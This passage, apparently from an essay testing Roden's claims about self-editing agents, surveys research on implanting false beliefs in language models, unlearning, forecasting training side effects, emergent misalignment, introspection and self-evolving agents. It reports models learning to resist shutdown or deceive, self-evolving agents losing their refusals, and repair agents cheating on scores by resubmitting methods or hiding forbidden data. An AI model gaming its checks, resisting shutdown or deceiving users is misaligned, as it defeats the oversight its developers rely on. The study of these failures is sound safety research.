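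To test how deep a belief went, the researchers asked about it directly and also set tasks that depended on it. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial kitchens, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Another model then judged whether each answer fitted a world where cakes bake at 450°F better than the real one. This judge resembled Davidson's interpreter in a small way, because it relied on what the first model said and not on that model's parameters.

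AlphaEdit did badly throughout. Prompted models used the false claim in their work, but often gave it up when challenged. Most of the beliefs implanted by documents survived, both when Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, and when a second model argued against the beliefs for four turns. More time to think made little difference. One model that considered both temperatures acknowledged that 350°F was common advice and still chose 450°F.

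Blatant falsehoods were the hardest to implant. A model trained to believe in the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text. By the definition adopted above, it half believed the law. Implanted claims also differed in how the model represented them. In a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate true statements from implanted false ones using only the model's internal numbers. It caught most of the false ones but missed every false event dated after the end of the training data, and three of the five dated before it. The classifier may have picked up on quirks of the artificial documents, such as their frequent expressions of surprise, so catching a claim does not prove that the model disbelieved it.

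These edits also had unwanted effects. Without the added web pages and other precautions, models brought up the implanted subject where it didn't belong. For example, a model that had learned a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when asked about careers in health policy. Sutradhar and Roger report that models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a river that doesn't exist, although their scores on standard tests of ability barely changed.

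Sutradhar and Roger trained a model on documents about many false facts so that it would act on any new fact they placed in its instructions. After training on 10,000 facts, the model answered simple questions as if a new fact were true, without citing the instructions, 86 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the original model. They then rewarded it for not mentioning where the fact came from, and warn that this may have taught it only to keep quiet about the source. An agent that tests an edit by interviewing a copy faces the same problem, because training may have changed what the copy says more than what it would do.

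### Whether deleted knowledge is gone

The agent with the milk memories wants to remove something. Researchers call it unlearning when they try to remove knowledge from a model. Ideally, the model would then behave as if it had never seen the material.

A language model often appears to have unlearned something when it hasn't. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, describes an experiment in which adding odd strings of text to a question recovered 54 per cent of the knowledge the model had supposedly forgotten. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, show that a simple linear calculation on the model's internal numbers can also extract the information. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that three unlearning methods stopped the model from giving the answer, but a separate decoder could still extract it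 from inside the model.

Further training is another way to tell whether unlearning removed facts or only hid them. Suppose a model has unlearned a hundred facts and then relearns five of them. If some of the other ninety-five also come back, the unlearning had probably only hidden them, since the new examples could not have taught them. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) uses this kind of test. The new training need not concern the forgotten material. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), harmless examples from a separate set can bring it back, and what matters may be how closely their syntax resembles that of the forgotten material.

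Recovering knowledge from a model doesn't always show that the knowledge was still there. *SoK* notes that one attack method is powerful enough to make a model produce information it never learned. A decoder that extracts a fact shows that the information is present, but not that the model would ever use it. If a belief is a stable pattern of answers and inferences, a model that no longer gives the answer or makes inferences from it has lost the belief, even if traces of the information remain.

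But those traces make the future harder to predict. An agent might cut the link between milk and its unpleasant memories, confirm on a copy that milk no longer brings them back, and then find that it does again after an unrelated edit to its grammar. The test would have been accurate when the agent ran it. So an agent that edits itself repeatedly has to consider how each edit will affect the results of earlier ones, as well as its current beliefs.

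### Forecasting the side effects

Some of these side effects turn out to be predictable before the edit. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, take the list of numbers h that a model has at one middle layer when it finishes reading the subject of a fact, and compare the lists for two facts i and j:

score(i, j) = cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)

The score is close to 1 if the two lists point in nearly the same direction, and 0 if they have nothing in common. The ROME formula suggests why this similarity should matter, because there an edit also changes the model's output for other facts in proportion to how much their keys overlap with the edited fact's key. Baser and colleagues tested the score on 1,000 pairs of facts in each of three models, with five editing methods. They edited one fact in each pair and measured how much the model's predictions about the other changed. The rank correlation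 between the score and the change was between about 0.70 and 0.92, where 1 would mean that the score ranked the pairs exactly by the size of the change. An older method that compares how training would adjust the parameters for each fact did clearly worse.

This helps in deciding what to check, because an edit to a political fact can disturb a fact about music that no one would think to ask about. But the score predicts the size of a change, and a belief can survive a large change. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.95 to 0.70, the model will usually still give it. The pairs also included effects of very different sizes, which are easier to rank than similar ones.

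Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, found a simpler warning sign. They trained models on short, odd texts, one of which associates joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards a model might also say that polluted water or human skin was vermilion. They measured the spread by

average of (probability of "vermilion" after training ÷ probability before)

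over a set of unrelated sentences about colour. In 1,320 such experiments, the best predictor was how likely the model had found the key word in the new text before it learned the text. If that probability was below about one in a thousand, the word tended to spread to other sentences, and above that it hardly did. Sun and colleagues could then reduce the spread by at least half, for example by rewriting the text so that the word came as less of a surprise.

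These are the sort of rough regularities that Davidson accepted. If a model's pattern of answers counts as mental, they contradict Roden's 2018 premise that nobody can infer mental facts from physical ones. In 2015 he allowed for such regularities but argued that they may fail when the design changes. The evidence on this point is mixed. The threshold of one in a thousand held in three families of models, PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama, which differ in their details and training. However, all three share a general design and predict text. If an agent redesigned itself so that it no longer predicted words, there would be no such probability to measure.

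The experiments also can't show how well a model would foresee the results of editing itself, because people chose the edits and judged the outcomes. The researchers kept the original model for comparison, and the edit didn't change their own memories or their sense of what was reasonable. A self-editing model would lack the second advantage. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained were poor at reporting how they had been changed. When asked which false claim they had recently learned, some could name the right subject, but they named it about as often when asked for a true claim. They seem to have detected that the subject was prominent, but not that the claim was false. With the precautions against unwanted mentions in place, they could hardly identify the subject at all.

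Slocum and colleagues also tried to predict which of 24 false claims a model would come to believe. The probability that the unedited model gave to the false answers in a multiple-choice test accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the variation on most of their measures of belief. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, were much less predictive. A model with access to its own probabilities could in principle use them to make the better prediction itself, but in these experiments the researchers measured them.

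## What training does to a language model's aims, and whether the change can be forecast

Roden's agent risks losing aims, such as its intention to boycott the cruel dairy, as well as beliefs. Further training can also change something like aims in a language model. As with beliefs, "aim" here means only a stable pattern, in this case of choices. A model aims to be honest if it tells the truth in many kinds of conversation, including ones where a lie would please the user.

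Researchers may be able to forecast what a round of training will do to a model's aims. Even if they can, the model itself may not be able to forecast the change, or even describe it afterwards. A system that changes itself might still keep its aims without forecasting anything, if it tests each change and undoes any that alter them.

### Insecure code and its side effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several language models on conversations in which an assistant supplies code with security holes. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise alarming answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a Qwen model built for coding. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers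 or users want.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the conversations presented as educational. Neither had the effect. The educational version also taught the models to write insecure code, so bad code alone can't explain what spread to other conversations. The result seems to have depended on why someone would write such code. To foresee this side effect from a list of the new parameters, an agent would have to recover something like that difference in purpose, and Davidson doubted that physical descriptions could supply it.

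Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Betley's group found the effect by accident. This favours Roden, at least historically, because the researchers had chosen the data and knew what they wanted the training to do, yet the change in the models' behaviour still surprised them.

However, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only two of 12 open models showed the effect consistently. Models usually learned their task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90 per cent of the performance. Training on secure code, the control, can also increase unsafe answers. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-14B on each kind of code. Its rate of unsafe answers rose from 40.75 per cent to 45.4 per cent after insecure code, and to 47.85 per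 cent after secure code.

A single rate of this sort also hides which behaviours changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight behaviours separately and finds that models with similar overall rates can have changed in different ways. An agent that wants to keep one particular intention would learn little from the overall rate.

Training also has unexpected effects outside the laboratory. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions a dataset about business skills that Anthropic used to train its model Claude Opus 4.7. The data made the model more dishonest, which was discovered once the model was in use.

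### Forecasting from the training data

Ye and colleagues used automated searches to find many more datasets like this. The searches wrote or selected sets of about 150 questions and answers, trained a small model on each set, and checked whether a chosen behaviour became more common. They found 6,575 datasets that cause one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or talking like someone from the nineteenth century. One dataset consists of everyday questions with ordinary answers, yet a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

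They then asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and pick which one of the eight behaviours each would cause. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check picked a behaviour that the dataset did cause in 63 per cent of trials. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, because many datasets cause several of the eight. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86 per cent, but much of this came from answering "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of these datasets cause. When only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counted as correct, the researchers scored 21 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 57 per cent, against 12.5 per cent for guessing.

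These scores show that careful reading is a poor safeguard against datasets whose effects are hard to guess. The search favoured such datasets, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary training surprises people. Some datasets also failed to cause their side effect when Ye and colleagues trained on them a second time, so even someone who understood the data perfectly might be unable to predict the result of a particular training run.

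Another result from Ye and colleagues bears on Roden's claim that regularities fail when the design changes. Their searches used a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They then trained five other models on the same datasets, including one about eight times as large and two from a different family. Of all the datasets, 72 per cent caused the behaviour in all five models, but only 53 per cent did so among those whose effect the automated readers had all failed to guess. The side effects therefore carry over quite well to other models, but less well when the readers could not guess them, which is when an agent would most need a warning.

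Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, had more success with a statistical method. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested them for 16 kinds of failure, such as deception or flattering the user. Each test question was multiple-choice, with one misaligned answer. A failure counted as having emerged if the model picked the misaligned answers more often after training and the increase was larger than harmless training would explain. The forecaster had to give the probability of this before the training.

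They scored forecasters by a measure called AUROC:

AUROC = the chance that a case in which the failure emerged got a higher forecast than a case in which it didn't

A perfect forecaster scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models, asked directly for a probability, scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Chen, Lee and colleagues then split the problem up. Their method uses four numbers:

1. how often this kind of failure emerged in earlier training runs
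2. how coherently the new data push towards it, as judged by a language model that reads samples of the data
3. the strongest such push towards any of the failures
4. how often the untrained model already picks the misaligned answer

A simple formula turns these into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

Here x₁ to x₄ are the four numbers after rescaling, and past results determine the weights w₀ to w₄. This method scored 0.801 and relied almost entirely on the third number. Data that push hard in one bad direction tend to cause other failures.

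Chen, Lee and colleagues fitted the weights to results from weaker models, then tested the forecaster on five stronger models and on datasets not used in the fitting. Its success is evidence against Roden, because regularities found in one set of models also held in another.

How much would such a forecast help? On a test set in which half the cases were failures, the method classified 69.7 per cent correctly. Suppose it is right 70 per cent of the time about failures and non-failures alike. In the original test set, failures emerged in about 22 per cent of cases. Among the cases that the forecaster calls safe, the proportion would be

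(0.22 × 0.3) / (0.22 × 0.3 + 0.78 × 0.7) ≈ 0.11

so listening to the forecast would halve the risk. That is useful for one edit. But after 20 independent edits that the forecaster had called safe, the chance of having avoided the failure every time would be only about 10 per cent.

Roden assumes that his agent can at least foresee the physical result of an edit, and even this is hard in practice. *Loss* measures how badly a model predicts text, and a program can calculate it from the parameters and the text. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests how well language models can forecast the final loss of a training run from partway through. In one run, the loss was 0.625 partway through and 0.526 at the end. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 predicted 0.535 from the loss curve so far. When it was also given details of the run, including that the training would go through the same data ten times,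 it predicted 0.210. With such details, it forecast too low a loss in most runs of this kind and usually gave memorisation as the reason, so more information about the edit made its forecasts worse.

### Forecasting from the model's internal numbers

A forecaster can also look inside the model. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues treat a character trait as a direction in the lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads and writes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to find one. Starting from a description of the trait, such as "evil", researchers run the model in two ways, once under instructions that bring the trait out and once under instructions that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the averages:

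v = (average numbers with the trait) − (average numbers without it)

Adding a multiple of v while the model runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting one suppresses it.

Someone can use the same vector to screen training data before any training. They run the untrained model on the data, average its internal numbers into a list h, and calculate how far h points along v:

projection = (h · v) / |v|

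For example, if v = (3, 4) and a dataset gives h = (2, 1), the projection of h onto v is (6 + 4)/5 = 2. If ordinary data give h = (1, 0), the projection is 3/5 = 0.6. The first dataset would then seem more likely to push the model towards the trait.

Wang and colleagues tested a closely related idea without choosing a trait in advance. To approximate the effect of training on a dataset, they averaged the model's internal numbers over the dataset, then added a multiple of this average while a model that had not been trained on it answered questions. Each of their four main datasets has a hidden bias towards one thing, such as pandas, although people and language models had removed every example that seemed to be about it. The table gives the percentage of answers in which Qwen3-14B named that thing as its favourite animal, place or leader.

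| What the data favoured | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The first two forecasts are good. The third is right about the direction of the change but far off on its size. The fourth is completely wrong, because training on data meant to favour New York almost abolished the preference. Wang and colleagues also tried several strengths for the added average and reported the best result, but a real forecaster would have to choose one without knowing the outcome.

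Li and colleagues used internal numbers to forecast where emergent misalignment would show up. They took 822 prompts from real conversations with chatbots, each of which a model could answer in a harmful way. In the untrained model they measured how far each prompt lay from the harmful training data:

distance = 1 − cos(h, c)

where h is the model's list of numbers for the prompt and c is the average list for the training data. After training, the prompts closest to the data tended to draw the most harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with about −0.07 in models without the harmful training. They averaged the harm over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of the model that gave the best correlation, so a forecast for a single prompt would probably be less accurate. The distance also indicates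 which conversations training will affect most, without indicating how bad the worst will be.

Li and colleagues also conclude, though many others disagree, that emergent misalignment is not a change of persona. On the persona view, a model trained on insecure code in effect takes on a malicious character, which then shows in everything it does. Li and colleagues found that rewriting the same training content in another format, such as medical advice as computer code, cut the misalignment by about half. They also extracted a direction for misalignment from models trained on different data. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar, but those for medical advice and insecure code had almost nothing in common. When they told an untrained model to play an evil character, its answers showed no trend with distance.

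By contrast, Chen, Lee and colleagues found that pushing a model strongly towards one failure tends to produce many others. Both findings could be true if the effects of harmful training spread widely but are strongest in similar conversations. If training mostly switches a model between a few characters, an agent could forecast much of an edit's effect by asking which character it suggests, and folk psychology would be the right tool. If the changes are local, the agent would do better to measure distances between lists of numbers. Such distances could be part of the new idiom that Roden thinks hyperplastic agents would need.

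Li and colleagues used a model's internal numbers to predict the verdicts that another language model reached by reading the answers for their meaning. This is further evidence against Roden's 2018 premise about inferring mental facts from physical ones, though the verdicts were a rough measure because they agreed only moderately with human ones.

Some of these internal regularities survive a lot of training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that directions for traits form early in a model's first and longest stage of training, and can still steer the model after the later stages that turn it into an assistant. If so, an agent's log from before a long series of edits could still be useful afterwards, as long as the edits don't change the agent's general design.

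### What a model knows about its own change

Roden's agent has to forecast its own changes, and it might have an advantage if it can look inward. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models know things about themselves that an outsider couldn't learn from watching them. They asked models to predict features of their response to a prompt, such as its second letter, without writing the response first. After training on such questions, GPT-4o was right 49.4 per cent of the time on new sets of prompts, up from 32.6 per cent.

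They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first, and it predicted the first model's behaviour less accurately than the first model did. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, managed 31.8 per cent after training on Llama's behaviour. GPT-4o likewise predicted its own behaviour better than Llama predicted it. If a model knew itself only from its training examples, a second model trained on the same examples should have predicted it equally well.

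In another experiment, closer to Roden's case, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They didn't tell it how it would now answer other questions, but its predictions partly adjusted to the change. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, they matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

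This is modest evidence against extreme pessimism about self-knowledge, but it doesn't address Roden's claim about foresight, because the model described itself after the change. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may do this by working out internally what it would say and then reporting some feature of that answer. A model that does this before an edit learns only what it would say at that point. To forecast the edit's effects, it would also need to know how the edit will alter the process that produces its answers.

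Even a model's advantage over outsiders in predicting itself is in dispute. Binder and colleagues found no such advantage when they asked whether a model would change its answer after a hint or an "Are you sure?" Their models also failed to predict features of their longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that two smaller models, trained to predict how they would behave in altered situations, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

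Training a model to report its own behaviour can also change that behaviour, according to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026). One Llama model changed so much that its reports partly described the model it used to be. Google's Gemma hardly changed, and its reports were nearly accurate after one round of training. An agent could in principle repeat the training until its reports matched its behaviour, but each round is another edit and may affect attitudes that the reports don't cover.

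Models can sometimes describe new habits without practice at self-prediction. For example, a model that has learned to take risks might call itself a risk-taker even though no training example described it that way. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) produced this kind of awareness with a very small change to a model's parameters. The change had the same simple form as the edit that altered where a model placed the Space Needle. But the awareness was specific to one domain. An agent might therefore notice that its attitude to risk has changed and miss a change in its attitude to cows.

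A more deliberate approach is to train an add-on that makes such reports. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), researchers take many versions of one model, teach each one a behaviour, and train a single add-on so that every version describes its own behaviour. They then test the add-on on versions it hasn't seen. An agent could use something like this to examine an edited copy of itself. Someone would have to train the add-on on versions whose behaviour they already knew, and that knowledge is a kind of log. Roden would expect the add-on to fail after a thorough redesign.

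Only Chen, Lee and colleagues had models forecast the effect of their own future training. They gave a model a description of a failure and a preview of the data, and asked how likely it was to develop the failure. The models' AUROC was 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. This fits Roden's view, but Chen, Lee and colleagues warn against reading much into it. The models were weaker than the other forecasters, and even the stronger forecasters did badly when asked for a probability directly. The models may therefore be poor at forecasting in general, not just at forecasting themselves.

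### Agents that learn from their own experience

Researchers have also built agents that change themselves as they work. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe such an agent as

θ = (model, memory, tools, workflow)

and its changes as

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

where τ is the record of what the agent just did, r is the feedback it received, and f is the procedure that turns these into the next version of the agent. An agent might retrain its model on problems that it set itself, save lessons in its memory, write new tools, or reorganise the steps it follows.

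Shao and colleagues found that safe behaviour got worse along all four of these paths. The clearest case involves memory. A coding agent whose parameters did not change spent three rounds fixing software faults and saved the strategies that seemed to work. Once it could use the saved strategies, its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

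The lessons in that memory were about repairing software and were written in ordinary language. An agent could have understood every sentence without suspecting that the lessons would weaken its refusals. Roden attributes the unpredictability of such losses to the gap between physical and mental descriptions, but this edit was already written as the kind of advice people give one another. Holism explains the case better, because the effect of advice on an agent depends on everything else the agent accepts.

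In other tests the agents learned something false about what people want. Shao and colleagues gave language models a memory of past cases in which certain actions had earned good feedback. A service agent began to offer refunds nobody had asked for. A medical agent that had learned that reassurance earned good feedback told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. In more than 60 per cent of such cases, leading models repeated what had worked before, to the detriment of the user or the business they served.

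The procedure f gave the agent feedback on its success at the task, but not on whether it would go on refusing harmful requests, so these results support Roden less strongly than they seem to. An agent may well lose an aim it never checks, and the results don't show whether checking would have saved it. In one experiment, Shao and colleagues measured safety every ten steps as a model trained itself for 200 steps. Safety declined gradually, so a system that took the same measurements could have noticed the trend and stopped. The results count more against Omohundro's expectation that every capable agent will protect its goals, although he could reply that these agents are still far from the rational ones in his argument.

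Later work mostly agrees with these findings. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that agents became less safe along each of the four paths. For example, SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains itself on increasingly difficult tasks, had its rate of completing unsafe tasks rise from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent. Experience of harmless tasks alone can also make an agent less safe. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tests for this by keeping the model fixed, letting the agent build up memories of ordinary web browsing or household chores, and then giving it harmful instructions.

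*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also finds that self-changing agents often pick up bad strategies, but agents that modified themselves while interacting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became no less safe. That test covered only a few open models. *SEABench* (2026) criticises earlier studies for relying on short tasks and on tests designed for other purposes, and tries to establish whether an agent's changes to itself cause its failures.

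Testing after each change can also fail when changes interact. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) trains a model on documents that associate two behaviours with the same character. The link shows only later, when fine-tuning on one behaviour also brings out the other. An agent that tested itself after training on the documents could find nothing wrong, then lose an aim after a second edit that would have been harmless without the first. This case supports Roden more than cases where nobody checked for the loss, because here even a competent test can mislead the agent about which edit is safe to make next.

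### Repair by trial and measurement

Researchers have also let AI systems fix aims that training got wrong. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to repair in small language models. The failures included deception, inventing facts, and giving in to a user's mistaken opinion. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel, repeating the same cycle:

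1. The agent reads about earlier attempts and proposes a training method.
2. A separate monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model.
3. The agent trains the small model for about half an hour.
4. A separate program scores the result, and the agent uses the score in choosing what to try next.

The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

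closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests of the same failure. If a method scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, the geometric mean is about 0.33, compared with an ordinary average of 0.43. A zero on any test makes the geometric mean zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by training a model for one test alone.

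For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods mostly worked in longer conversations too, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked with only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

This is the best evidence for Roden's critics. He says that the agent's list of what its edits should achieve can't usefully contain psychological items. "Stop giving in when the user is wrong" is as psychological as most items on such a list, and the agents made real progress with it without a law connecting parameters with aims. They didn't need much foresight either, because they could try around 150 methods and keep the best. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours but no way to test them. The agents' best methods beat the best human idea for every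 failure that the humans tackled. As Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge, the comparison was unequal, since the humans had to predict what would work while the agents could run tests.

Testing a copy has predictable limits. Researchers had already described the failures and knew how to measure them. The agents checked that general abilities hadn't suffered, but a small model could have lost some other good habit unnoticed. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also makes the best method look better than it is. In 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, the agents cheated, for instance by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score by chance, or by hiding their use of forbidden data. An agent that wanted its own edits to pass would also be tempted to cheat, and might be able to alter the scoring program as well.

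The agents repaired other models but did not change themselves. In the experiment closest to self-repair, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version came close to the released version's performance on the same ten failures.

### Why none of these systems is hyperplastic

People can alter a single parameter of a language model, but the agents that change themselves make much coarser changes than a hyperplastic agent would. They choose tasks, write notes or generate examples, and when an agent retrains its model, a standard training algorithm determines how each parameter changes. In the notation of Shao and colleagues, θ changes while f stays as people wrote it. The agents also have no control over the design of the chips they run on.

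Even an agent that can rewrite its parameters, the program that runs them and f itself would be hyperplastic only if it kept that ability. None of the experiments above tests whether an agent can keep it through many rounds of use.

The experiments are therefore evidence about agents that can change themselves only modestly. For these agents, some regularities carry over from weaker models to stronger ones and between model families, though not reliably enough to trust over a long series of edits. But as in the experiments on beliefs, all the models share a general design. To test Roden's claim about a protean agent, researchers would have to change that design and see whether forecasts based on the old one still came true.
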